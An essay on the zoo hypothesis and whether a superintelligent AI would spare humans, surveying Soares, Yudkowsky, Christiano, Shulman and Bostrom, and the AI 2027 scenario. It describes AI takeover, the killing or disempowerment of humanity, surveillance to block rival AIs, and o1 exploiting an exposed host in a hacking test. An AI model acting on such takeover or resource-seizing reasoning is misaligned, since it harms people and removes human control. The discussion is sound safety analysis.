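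If complete surveys found nothing, Zuckerman would put the number of communicative civilizations in the Galaxy below about 100,000, because the 200,000 nearby stars make up one in every 100,000 stars of their kind in the Galaxy. About two million such stars have passed within 100 light years of us in the two billion years since Earth's air became rich in oxygen. No civilization from any of them seems to have left a probe in orbit here, which suggests a tighter limit of about 10,000 civilizations.

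Both limits are looser than they look, because each is the number at which we should expect one civilization within reach, and we would still have a 37 percent chance of finding none. For 95 percent confidence, the limits would have to be three times as high.

More importantly, they apply only to civilizations trying as hard as their technology allows to be found. Zuckerman explicitly excludes those that are indifferent to contact and those that hide. The calculation therefore leaves out the zoo's keepers, and if they forbade others to signal us, every survey would find nothing.

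Waste heat is harder to suppress than a signal. The science fiction writer James Cambias, whose objections Centauri Dreams reports, argues that a civilization capable of large-scale interstellar operations cannot hide its star system, because we would see its heat, radio emissions and lasers. If he is right, a zoo cannot stay secret, because those inside it will detect the civilization that runs it.

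The best current test is Project Hephaistos, which checked about five million stars for the infrared glow of a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around a star. It found seven candidates, at least one of which has turned out to be a background galaxy. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, calculate that if all seven are false, fewer than about one star in 1.5 million has a detectable swarm today. But swarms may break up quickly. If they last only 1,000 years, the average star could have had six or seven of them over ten billion years, even under this limit. Cambias's argument also assumes that keepers use a great deal of energy, but a local keeper with a few sentinels might not.

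### Objects left in the Solar System

An object on the Moon could have been there for billions of years, which is Crawford's main reason for looking close to home. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out how much an unsuccessful search should reassure us. They assumed that a probe would measure between 1 and 10 metres. If someone starts with even odds that a region contains one, and then searches a fraction *f* of it finely enough to see the probe, the probability that the region is empty becomes

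1 / (2 − *f*).

Searching half the region and finding nothing raises the probability that it contains no probe from 50 percent to 67 percent. A search too coarse to detect a probe leaves that probability at 50 percent, however much of the region it covers.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu estimated that people had adequately searched at least 70 percent of Earth's surface, at most half of the Moon's, at most a tenth of Mars's, and no more than a thousandth of the asteroid belt. The lunar figure has presumably risen since 2011, because NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has kept photographing the surface at resolutions down to half a metre. But a 10-metre satellite looks much like a 10-metre boulder in such images, so searchers would also need to check for odd temperatures or minerals. In 2026 Crawford still wrote that we should "initiate" the search for artefacts.

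Crawford also assumes that keepers who wished to stay hidden would not leave artefacts to be found, so an empty Moon would be only weak evidence against them. It would be stronger evidence against Wandel's version, in which the watchers had no reason to hide until humans developed technology. Zuckerman argued similarly in *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019) that anyone who came here because Earth had life would have arrived long before humans, and would by now be all over the Solar System in plain sight. This assumes that the visitors came in large numbers and stayed. Still, a watcher who had not hidden for a billion years would have had many traces to remove.

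Finding an alien object would prove that another technological civilization has existed, but it would not show whether the object's makers were still watching.

### Dust that a quarantine could not stop

Keepers can decide not to leave their own equipment near Earth, but they may be unable to keep out debris from other civilizations. In the 1990s Arkhipov pointed out that any spacefaring civilization produces debris, and that some of it will escape into interstellar space. If a star is bright enough, its light pushes out the smallest grains. These drift with the interstellar gas, and some reach the Moon, where there is no weather to destroy them. Crawford and others now call them Arkhipov particles. The civilizations that produced them may never have heard of Earth and may have died out long ago.

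Pinault and colleagues calculated what we would learn from finding no such grains in a cubic metre of lunar soil. Tough grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius could survive in space for 100 million to a billion years and travel thousands of light years. Meteorite impacts would mix them into the top metre or so of soil, which holds a record of about four billion years. Finding none in a cubic metre would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that stars like the Sun or slightly brighter had each released more than about a tenth of Earth's mass in lasting debris over ten billion years.

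Human spacecraft are leaving the Solar System at a rate of about 100 kilograms a year. After a billion years at that rate, we would still be about five trillion times below that limit. Even Crawford's ten billion civilizations could escape notice. They would have arisen at about one star in ten, so the average civilization would have to grind nearly a whole Earth into dust before the test was likely to detect them. Finding nothing in a cubic metre would be evidence against a history of giant engineering projects that fell apart, but not against many civilizations of modest size.

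The same sample would be much better at detecting tiny sensors that a keeper had scattered over the Moon. If the sensors were a micrometre in radius and spread evenly, finding none would limit the total to about 0.4 kilograms per billion years. But if the keeper had put them all in one patch of 100 square kilometres, searchers who didn't know where to look would need to sample some 380,000 sites to have a good chance of finding it.

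Nobody has done this search yet. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of material, between a quarter and a third of a cubic metre, and examining every grain in a full cubic metre is beyond present laboratory practice. Pinault's group has trained an image-recognition program to pick out suspicious grains and demonstrated it on imitation lunar soil mixed with ground-up satellite parts. The limits also assume that every grain remains recognizable after hitting the Moon and that the searchers miss none. If they recognized only one in ten, the limits would be ten times weaker.

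A Galactic Club might forbid its members to release debris, but it could not have stopped civilizations that lived before it was founded. Grains they released could still be in the lunar soil. Finding such grains would rule out an empty Galaxy but not the zoo hypothesis.

### Living planets without technology

Keepers would also find it difficult to hide the planets on which they and others evolved. Crawford suggests that finding many rich biospheres but no sign of technology might hint at a zoo. The absence would be all the stranger because a single planet like Earth could produce dozens of technological species over a billion years or more.

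This test could shift the odds in either direction. Suppose rich biospheres must be common if the Galaxy contains a zoo with many independent civilizations, but have a 30 percent chance of being common if it contains no other technology. If astronomers found that rich biospheres are common, odds of 3 to 1 in favour of no other technology would become 0.9 to 1, slightly favouring the zoo. If they found that rich biospheres are very rare, a zoo with many civilizations would be almost ruled out, but one with a single keeper would still be possible because it requires only one living planet besides ours.

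The 30 percent stands for the possibility that complex life is common but something usually prevents it from developing technology. Crawford recognizes that such a barrier would produce the same observations as a zoo. To choose a figure, we would need to know how likely each step from complex life to technology is, and Earth is our only example.

Astronomers are still far from being able to count biospheres. The James Webb Space Telescope has begun to study the atmospheres of planets around other stars, but the instruments that might find life on many Earth-like planets, such as NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, do not exist yet. Zuckerman assumes that a tenth of potentially habitable planets have lasting life, but admits the figure could be too high by orders of magnitude. Crawford thinks we may eventually have to send probes to the planets.

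### Asking the keepers

If extraterrestrials are watching us, we could talk to them. In *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, de Magalhães proposed using ordinary radio and television stations, since anyone studying human civilization would presumably be following our broadcasts. The message would mention the zoo hypothesis, say that we wanted contact, and ask for help, because a species with nuclear weapons may need help to survive. The watchers could answer on the same frequencies. Allen Tough had earlier set up a website inviting extraterrestrials to get in touch, for instance by email, but de Magalhães doubted that they could use our internet.

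Most objections to sending messages to extraterrestrials concern the danger of revealing our position. De Magalhães's proposed test would avoid these objections by using transmitters that are already running and addressing only beings who already know where we are. It would also cost very little. In 2015 he set up a website where people could help draft the invitation. Nobody has announced a reply to this or any other message.

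De Magalhães lists three possible explanations for getting no reply to a message: nobody is there, extraterrestrials are watching but missed it, or they received it and ignored it. Keepers whose policy is not to make contact would probably ignore a message, so silence would barely change the odds. If there were a 1 percent chance that they would answer, silence would raise the odds of an empty Galaxy over a watched one from 3 to 1 to about 3.03 to 1.

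Silence after an explicit request for help could still matter morally. Any keepers have so far watched people suffer without being asked directly to help. If we asked and they stayed silent, they would have decided to refuse, and de Magalhães thinks they would owe us a justification if we ever met. They could no longer excuse their inaction during a pandemic, for example, by saying that nobody had asked.

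### Unidentified aerial phenomena

Some people believe that we have already seen signs of aliens watching Earth. Schulze-Makuch cites reports of unidentified aerial phenomena as a second reason to favour the zoo hypothesis, though he grants that they are too speculative for a truly scientific argument. He says that if some of the phenomena were alien craft, their owners evidently do not interfere much.

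Crawford gives three reasons to doubt that unexplained sightings involve extraterrestrials. There is no logical connection between the two, there is no persuasive evidence of one, and visitors on Earth today would imply a heavily populated Galaxy, of which we see no other sign. The third reason is weaker against the zoo hypothesis than against other views, because a zoo's keepers are supposed to hide that population. But keepers who can conceal a whole Galaxy from our telescopes should also be able to avoid being seen by pilots, so the hypothesis would need to explain why the sightings happen. Crawford still thinks the phenomena are worth studying, because unexplained events may teach us something new.

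### Whether the hypothesis can fail

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu divide the zoo hypothesis into two versions. In the testable version, the visitors do not try to hide their probes, and we have not found them because we have not looked hard enough. In the untestable version, the visitors hide on purpose, and since we can credit them with any technology we like, no search could count against this version. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu call it "faith-based" and a distraction from scientific work. Their division lets scientists test part of the idea, but the testable version drops Ball's central claim that the keepers do not want us to find them.

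Schulze-Makuch replies that deliberate hiding would eventually fail. Better instruments would let us see the keepers' home worlds and make it harder for their ships to avoid us, and at some point they would have an accident. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch argue that humanity may be able to tell the two alternatives apart within half a century if it keeps exploring. Schulze-Makuch has bet Crawford a bottle of whiskey that some proof of extraterrestrial intelligence will turn up within 15 years.

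This reply assumes that we are catching up with the keepers. If they are a million years ahead of us, or the 2.5 billion that Crawford's figures suggest, 50 years of better telescopes may make no difference. We have a better chance of detecting them through an accident, because even very capable beings might make mistakes over such a long time. But any accidents so far have left nothing that we recognize.

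Another answer to the charge doesn't depend on catching up. The zoo hypothesis is a family of hypotheses about keepers with different habits, and searches could rule out many of them. Suppose that half of its 10 percent in the first table belongs to keepers who would give off noticeable heat or leave objects behind, and half to keepers who would leave no detectable trace. If thorough searches found nothing, they would rule out the first half, and the odds favouring an empty Galaxy over a zoo would rise from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1. A defender could still argue for undetectable keepers, but would have to accept lower odds for the zoo hypothesis.

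Beyond that point, further silence would not change the probability that keepers are hiding flawlessly. It would depend on whether anyone would have both the ability and a reason to hide so well for so long, which we cannot learn from telescopes.

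## Which reasons for restraint would apply to digital minds

The usual reasons for restraint are meant for visitors from elsewhere, who can respect a younger civilization by staying away. Digital minds that arose on Earth would not have that option, because they would start out in data centres that people had built. They would also have learned much of what they knew from human writing. The people they spared would know who held power over them and how to build another AI.

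A misaligned AI might not care about any of the reasons for restraint, but we can still ask how each reason would apply to a digital mind that accepted it.

### Curiosity about humans

When Elon Musk introduced his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed to make its AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He argued that such an AI would favour humanity because humans are interesting, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Fogg's extraterrestrials, who keep nature preserves for the information in them, have much the same motive.

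In February 2026 Musk gave a fuller version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. Eliminating humans would free the resources for only a few more robots, all much alike, and would destroy the information humanity holds. Musk presented this as likely but not certain. He also thought it foolish to assume humans could control AI once there was a million times more silicon intelligence than biological. The plan therefore relies on the AI's interest in people to protect them once they can no longer protect themselves.

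A curious AI would compare humans with the most interesting thing it could make from the same resources, not just with rocks and identical robots, as Musk does. Patel raised this objection in his interview with Musk, asking why the AI would not prefer whatever it could turn humans into. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI bored by identical robots could make different ones. He also points out that an AI whose goal is to understand the universe could most easily answer where humanity is going if humanity were going nowhere.

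Musk is right that it helps if a human reserve uses few resources. Humans would only have to be more interesting than whatever else the AI could do with those resources. But that advantage might not last. If the AI at first learned 1,000 times as much from the reserve as from using the same resources elsewhere, and that ratio halved every century, the advantage would be gone after about a thousand years. A living society keeps producing new things to study, so the ratio might level off instead, but possibly too low to save the reserve.

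Even lasting curiosity might not be good for people. Scott Alexander writes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that when scientists take an interest in fruit flies, it "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then continue with simulations. If it found fingerprints more interesting than cooking, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. Fortune (2023) compared Musk's plan to the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer has killed everyone except five people, whom it tortures for entertainment or revenge.

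Developers would also find it hard to give an AI exactly the curiosity they intend. They can reward behaviour that looks curious, but several goals produce the same behaviour in training. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that is curious only about things that already exist. It would explore jungles and distant moons as its developers hoped, but might later forbid people to have children because new people would complicate the world it was studying.

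Digital minds would have only one human civilization to study, which would give them a reason to be careful with it that an extraterrestrial researcher with thousands of inhabited planets lacks. But if they could scan people's brains and run the copies, they would no longer depend on a single specimen, and the original humans would lose this protection.

### A culture the AI already knows

Kuiper and Morris thought that complete contact would end a younger culture's independent development. An AI built on Earth could not heed that warning in time, because human culture would have shaped it before it could decide anything, and people would have spent years asking it questions. Anyone in a reserve who worked on a hard problem would suspect that the AI had already solved it. Ball's fear of becoming a perpetual pupil would come true unless the AI refused to answer.

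The AI could try to restore some human independence by withdrawing from view. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that resembles Ball's zoo. A "protector god" maximizes human happiness, but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. This might work after several generations, but the first inhabitants would remember building the AI.

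Digital minds might still value human culture for what it has already produced. That would be a weak protection, because they could keep books, films and recordings without keeping people. The discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what AI is likely to leave humanity, describes an extreme case in which a stingy superintelligence lets everyone die. It could restart humanity when that was more convenient, using genetic data, internet archives and a temporary society of AIs that pretended to be human. This would give humanity a future in some sense, but would not save anyone now alive.

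Learning from human writing might also help people by passing on human values to AIs. The essay suggests that training on human data, or partly successful attempts at alignment, could leave AIs with a slight concern for humanity. By comparison, we would probably not want a civilization of intelligent octopuses to go extinct if saving it took almost no effort and carried no risk. If most AIs learned from the same writing, this concern could also be a common cause of restraint, which would ease the problem of uniformity of motive.

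A critic in the same discussion replies that humans have a bad record with indigenous peoples and other species, and asks why AIs trained on human data should do better. Human writing contains arguments for conquest as well as for conservation, and an AI could describe respect for weaker beings convincingly without feeling any. Training on human writing therefore makes restraint more plausible than it would be in a mind with no human influence, but we can't infer from it which human attitudes the AI would adopt.

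### Fear of doing harm

Brin's merciful aliens keep quiet because they cannot foresee what contact would do to us. This reason would apply less to digital minds, because they would know human history in detail and would have talked with people all along, which is roughly the test Brin proposed when he invited aliens to join internet discussions. But they would be less sure what people would want when choosing among options no human had imagined.

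Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this problem through imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They can explain where food is but not what an infectious disease is, and a fungus spreads unchecked. In another, they may act only in ways an ant could recognize. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

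In a later memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred. They guard it against disease, meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants are secure but can never live anywhere else, because a hill in space would have to be different. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some ants away at close to the speed of light, though its members disagree about whether ants would like that.

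Conitzer discusses how people could direct a superintelligence, but a cautious keeper of a human reserve would face the same choices. It could limit itself to actions that people could understand, which would mean letting them die of things it could prevent, or it could act on its own theory of what they would want, which would mean governing them. The sacred ant hill comes closest to a reserve, and its ants are safe only because their keepers do so much for them.

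A more basic difficulty is that digital minds would share a star with humans. An extraterrestrial civilization can avoid harming Earth by doing nothing to it, but digital minds could ruin the planet for humans through their ordinary activities. AI 2027, a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a robot economy that could double in about a year without human help. If such an economy began on 1 percent of the Earth's surface and its use of land doubled every year, it would cover the planet in less than seven years. Solar collectors around the sun could later block Earth's sunlight.

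Digital minds that wanted to avoid harming people would therefore have to plan around them early and give up some land and sunlight. A civilization with billions of planets can postpone a decision about Earth for a million years, but digital minds might have to decide within the first decade.

### Self-government and a rival superintelligence

Visitors from another star can respect a society's self-government by staying out of its affairs, but digital minds might already be running human affairs. AI 2027 describes leaders and managers carrying on for a while after the AI has taken over, but only as a charade. To respect self-government then, the AI would have to hand real decisions back, possibly to people who had forgotten how to make them and didn't want to.

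*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how a superintelligence might adopt non-coercion as one of its aims and let existing beings keep some autonomy because they already exist, even if it could create something better in their place. This would be a more secure basis for a reserve than curiosity, because it would not depend on people remaining interesting.

But people who governed themselves could decide to build another AI. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives this as one reason a superintelligence indifferent to humans would kill them. Even if humans were no threat to it themselves, another superintelligence they built could be. Soares thinks removing people would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, since they would try to evade the monitoring.

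For most of Earth's history, the keepers in the zoo hypothesis could watch microbes, and later farmers, without having to consider intervening. They could leave that question until someone built a starship. But a superintelligence that humans had built would know from the start that humans could build one.

How much this matters depends on the AI's lead. An AI that had spent years improving itself and controlled most of the world's computer chips might have little to fear from a rival that people built in secret. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes a lead of this kind and concludes that protecting the wider world from human mistakes would take only a fraction of the resources that humans received. Soares's argument is strongest soon after a takeover, when the AI's lead is still small and it would be deciding whether to leave people alive.

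An AI with some reason to spare people could still restrict them. Tegmark's "gatekeeper", as Conn summarizes it, is a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building another. In this scenario, people have plenty of robots with slightly less than human intelligence, but technological progress stops for good. In two of Tegmark's other scenarios, humans limit their own technology. In one, a surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research, and in the other, society returns to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish.

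A reserve would involve a similar choice between inspecting what people do with computers and taking the computers away. Inspecting only the factories that make advanced chips would be the least intrusive policy, but it would work only while building a dangerous AI required many of those chips. If people found more efficient ways to build one, inspectors would also have to check ordinary computers, and perhaps read what researchers wrote to each other. Taking computers away would leave people with more privacy, but it would make their medicine much worse.

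Strict non-interference would rule out all contact, so neither policy qualifies. Either might still allow a good deal of self-government, much as an autonomous region can run its own schools, courts and hospitals while another government controls its defence. People in a reserve might even agree to a ban on building superintelligence, because a second superintelligence could kill them as easily as it could threaten the first.

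Much would depend on who could change the ban. If the inhabitants had agreed to its terms and could challenge an inspection, it would resemble a treaty. If the AI could extend the ban to any research it found worrying, people would govern themselves only where the AI had no objection. An AI far more powerful than the inhabitants could break a treaty whenever it liked, so even a treaty-like ban would depend on the AI's willingness to keep its word.

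### People kept for the AI's purposes

Musk has also described a worse future than the one he hopes curiosity will bring. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small habitats and zoos, and he called this "one possible outcome for us". In Tegmark's similar "zookeeper" scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Since the AI keeps them, it evidently has a use for them, but one that does not depend on their happiness.

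In the race ending of AI 2027, in which developers decide not to slow down, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and stores scans of the victims' brains "for future study or revival". By 2035 it has made human-like creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like settings all day, looking at reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything.

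The AI makes these creatures because they satisfy some of the drives it inherited from an earlier AI called Agent-4. The scenario doesn't explain these drives in detail, but training that rewarded Agent-4 for impressing people could plausibly have left it wanting approval. Real humans complain, so an AI that wanted only approval would do better to breed creatures that never complain.

The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that an AI would behave this way, but it shows why an interest in humans is not enough to ensure restraint. An AI may be interested in some feature of people, such as their complexity or their praise, and that feature may be easier to get from people who have been changed, or from something else.

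The table compares these arrangements with a self-governing reserve.

| Arrangement | What the AI wants | Who decides how people live |
|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper | To have some humans around | The AI |
| AI 2027 creatures | Approval, or something like it | The AI, which also designs them |
| Gatekeeper | No second superintelligence | People, except where AI research is concerned |
| Protector god | Human happiness | People, as far as they can tell |
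| Self-governing reserve | To let people live as they choose | People, within agreed limits |

One test of whether a reserve is self-governing or a zoo is what would happen if its inhabitants became dull. Suppose they gave up science and art, banned new buildings and spent their days fishing. An AI that respected their choices would let them live that way, but an AI that kept them only out of curiosity would have learned all it could from them within a few years, and might start a war to make them interesting again.

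### What digital minds could claim for themselves

If digital minds can be conscious, they may have moral claims of their own to the resources a reserve would use. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) introduce the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds could qualify by living on much less than a human body needs, or by thinking thousands of times faster, so that they had thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Their designers could also leave out boredom and much of the suffering that evolution gave us.

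Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. The energy for a reserve of 8 billion people could therefore support 960 billion digital minds. On a simple utilitarian view, which counts only total well-being, humans should then hand over everything and perish once they are no longer useful.

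*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that this case combines two different claims. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual who gains more from resources than any human could, but they also count how easily digital minds could become numerous. Someone who doubts that we can add up claims across people might accept that one mind with an enormous need comes before one human, but deny that a trillion minds with ordinary needs may together take away a human's means of living.

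Treating all minds equally would not preserve a human reserve. If every human and digital mind received the same income from a fixed fund, and digital minds multiplied quickly, each share would eventually be too small to keep a human alive but still enough for a digital mind. A reserve therefore requires either a limit on the number of digital minds or a larger share for each human than for each digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar claims to special treatment to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

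They nevertheless think a compromise could do well by almost everyone's standards. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent, a utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Most humans might consider it more than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would have created so much wealth.

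A strict utilitarian would still prefer to give humans nothing, since 0.01 percent of an enormous total is a great many lives. The compromise needs another reason, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest several, including bargaining and the possibility of moral error. Under the moral error argument, a digital mind should be willing to give up 0.01 percent of the total to spare humanity if it sees more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance that wiping humanity out would be as bad as losing everything else it values. This assumes that one can weigh moral theories against each other like bets, which philosophers dispute.

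Other grounds for privileging humans protect them less once digital minds hold power. One is that a community may favour its own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Humans could appeal to this principle while in charge, but digital minds could later use it to favour their own kind. Another ground is that parties may claim resources in proportion to their bargaining power, which would leave a powerless humanity with very little.

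Property rights look more promising. Many moral theories allow people to keep what they have even if others would benefit from it more, and humans were living on Earth before there were any digital minds. Taking Earth from them would be different from declining to share a newly settled planet. Shulman and Bostrom also compare humans to minorities whom we think it right to protect at considerable expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. We don't decide whether to keep elderly people alive by calculating how many younger people their pensions could feed.

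These arguments would matter only to digital minds that were open to them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans and to pass that wish on to their successors. Some people would object to designing minds to consent, as they would to parents engineering an obedient child. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers must give a digital mind some preferences, and that a concern for humans need not interfere with its other projects. This would be a good solution if developers could reliably choose an AI's preferences, but it would not help with a misaligned AI.

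### A good life without a future in space

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* regards a generous reserve granted by digital minds, with good medicine and little interference, as a likely outcome but also a great loss. It uses "permanent disempowerment" to mean a future in which people live very well on a tiny share of resources and can never obtain more. Nobody in the reserve could grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge, because that would take more matter and energy than the reserve had. In the very distant future, as usable energy ran out everywhere, a civilization with a small share would have to shrink or end sooner than one with a larger share.

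The essay estimates that Earth's descendants could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If Shulman and Bostrom's compromise covered all of them, humans would receive 0.01 percent, or 400,000 galaxies. A reserve around one star would be less than a billionth of a billionth of the total, even if each galaxy had only a billion stars. The compromise is therefore a much better deal for humans than the word "reserve" suggests, and approving of one arrangement does not imply approving of the other.

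People will disagree about how bad this loss would be. Few people alive today expect to own a galaxy, and a long, healthy life on Earth would be better than most humans have ever had. For them, the difference between a reserve and extinction is far greater than that between a reserve and an empire in space. But the essay considers everyone who might live later, and argues that humanity could have kept nearly all of those galaxies by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, until it knew how to build superintelligence safely. Waiting would be worse for people who are ill or old today and might have lived much longer with an AI's help.

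A commenter on the essay doubts that permanent disempowerment would be stable. AIs that valued humans slightly less would use the resources for something else and humanity would die out, while AIs that valued humans slightly more would give them a real share of power. Extinction may be less of a risk than this suggests once the AIs have spread to other stars, because even a very weak preference for preserving humans could be enough for them to leave one star alone. While the AIs were still confined to Earth, however, a human reserve would take up a large part of their resources.

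## Whether AIs that care slightly would spare humans

Once digital minds could build freely in space, a human reserve would take up only a tiny part of their resources. Some optimists infer that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, since the Solar System is so large. Critics reply that an AI with no desire to preserve humans would not do so just because it required few resources. The disagreement is therefore about how much, and in what way, an AI would have to care about people to give up even a tiny share of its resources to keep them alive.

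### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out what the price would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with collectors, and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap for Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of 6.4 million metres at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is

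*R*² / (4*d*²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares leaving the gap to asking Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods magnate with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would say no.

The comparison shows that a low price alone does not give anyone a motive to buy something. Arnault could afford a $77 cookie, but his wealth does not make him want one. Even if he gave money away at random, he would be unlikely to fund any particular $77 purchase, because his money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on.

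Yudkowsky's analogy does not show that an AI would lack the motive to spare humans. He says he means it narrowly, as an answer to people who rely on the size of the Solar System alone. Rich people sometimes pay for things of no practical use to them. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* who finds the analogy compelling notes that Jeff Bezos raised the engines of Apollo 11 from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian, but worries that we would not get to choose what the AI spent its resources on.

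Yudkowsky also calculates how little energy an AI would need to keep everyone alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The table compares the 800 gigawatts with two more generous allowances.

| What the AI leaves to humans | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for 8 billion human bodies | 0.8 terawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
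| Energy that humanity now uses for industry, transport and homes | About 20 terawatts | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | About 1 cent |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | About 174,000 terawatts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |

The first row leaves out the losses in growing food, which would raise the figure perhaps a hundredfold. Even so, an AI that cared about people could keep them alive in a much smaller solar system than ours, as Yudkowsky argues. But the table shows that leaving the whole planet in sunlight takes far more energy than keeping people alive requires, so an AI that cared only a little might prefer to house them somewhere smaller.

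### Whether an AI would want the last half-billionth

A superintelligence content with a few gigawatts would leave sunlight for humans without being asked. Yudkowsky argues, mainly on commercial grounds, that AI companies wouldn't settle for such a system. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered no one, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. AI companies want systems that can solve very hard problems, and he thinks training a system to solve them also trains it to be tenacious.

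His example is a hacking test that OpenAI gave to its o1 model in 2024. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found that a fault had left the host machine's controls exposed, and used them to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

This shows persistence within a task, which is different from wanting all the energy of a star. Yudkowsky has two further arguments that an AI would want that much. A lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that could take the least effort. And if training gave an AI a hundred unrelated goals, one of them would probably be a goal it could always advance a little further with a little more energy.

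The commercial argument is harder to rebut because it applies to AIs as a group. Modest AIs would protect Earth from an ambitious one only if they could stop it. This is the problem of uniformity of motive again, except that these AIs could already be on Earth.

### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them while pursuing something else. He roughly recalls that the living things on a square metre of ground hold about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a day. The AI could burn them to think or build faster, so its probes could set out sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of range. The AI could also take asteroids, but the forests would still be worth taking as long as they yielded more energy than it took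 to collect them.

Even if an AI left the forests alone, they would die when it enclosed the Sun with collectors, because plants cannot grow in the dark. Soares expects Earth to freeze too, though that would depend on where the collectors sent their waste heat.

Soares answers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows by saying that we do not yet know how to turn a cow's matter into something we would rather have. The number of horses fell dramatically when cars arrived, and the remaining horses are there because some people like them. An AI able to rearrange our atoms into something more useful would have no such reason to keep us, and it might also want to prevent us from building a rival.

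Heat from ordinary industry is a more convincing danger than an AI burning the forests for energy. A mature AI would have little reason to burn them, since all the plants on Earth hold about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a twenty-thousandth of a second. But an industry that used as much energy as humanity does now and doubled every year would, after 13 years, give off about as much heat as Earth receives from the Sun. Few people could survive that outside a cooled shelter. This could happen even if the AI didn't want anybody dead, and the AI would prevent it only if it wanted people alive.

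Soares's argument therefore works if the AI is completely indifferent. He defends that assumption only briefly in the essay, saying that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### Christiano's case for slight caring

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Soares's essay that this left out the most important question. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing them would set the AI back mostly through delay, because it would have to build more carefully to keep Earth livable, which Christiano thought would take something like an extra month. With so little at stake for the AI, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival outweighs anything it could gain by taking our resources.

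An AI that cares slightly is willing to spend a tiny share of its resources on what weaker beings want. Soares prefers to call this "pseudokindness", because he thinks "kindness" has too many other associations. Christiano points out that most societies would spend more than a trillionth of humanity's income, about $100 a year, on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

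In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano argued from the example of humans, the only minds of their kind that we have observed. He is confident that humans would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weak creatures want. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. That would make AIs at least a million times less caring than humans, so he thinks such a confident forecast needs an argument.

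Any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, however kind or unkind the species was, so humans don't ask this because of something peculiar to them. This is a reply to the possible argument that humans are impressed by kindness only because they happen to have it. Christiano does agree that it would be a mistake to expect AIs to love art because humans do.

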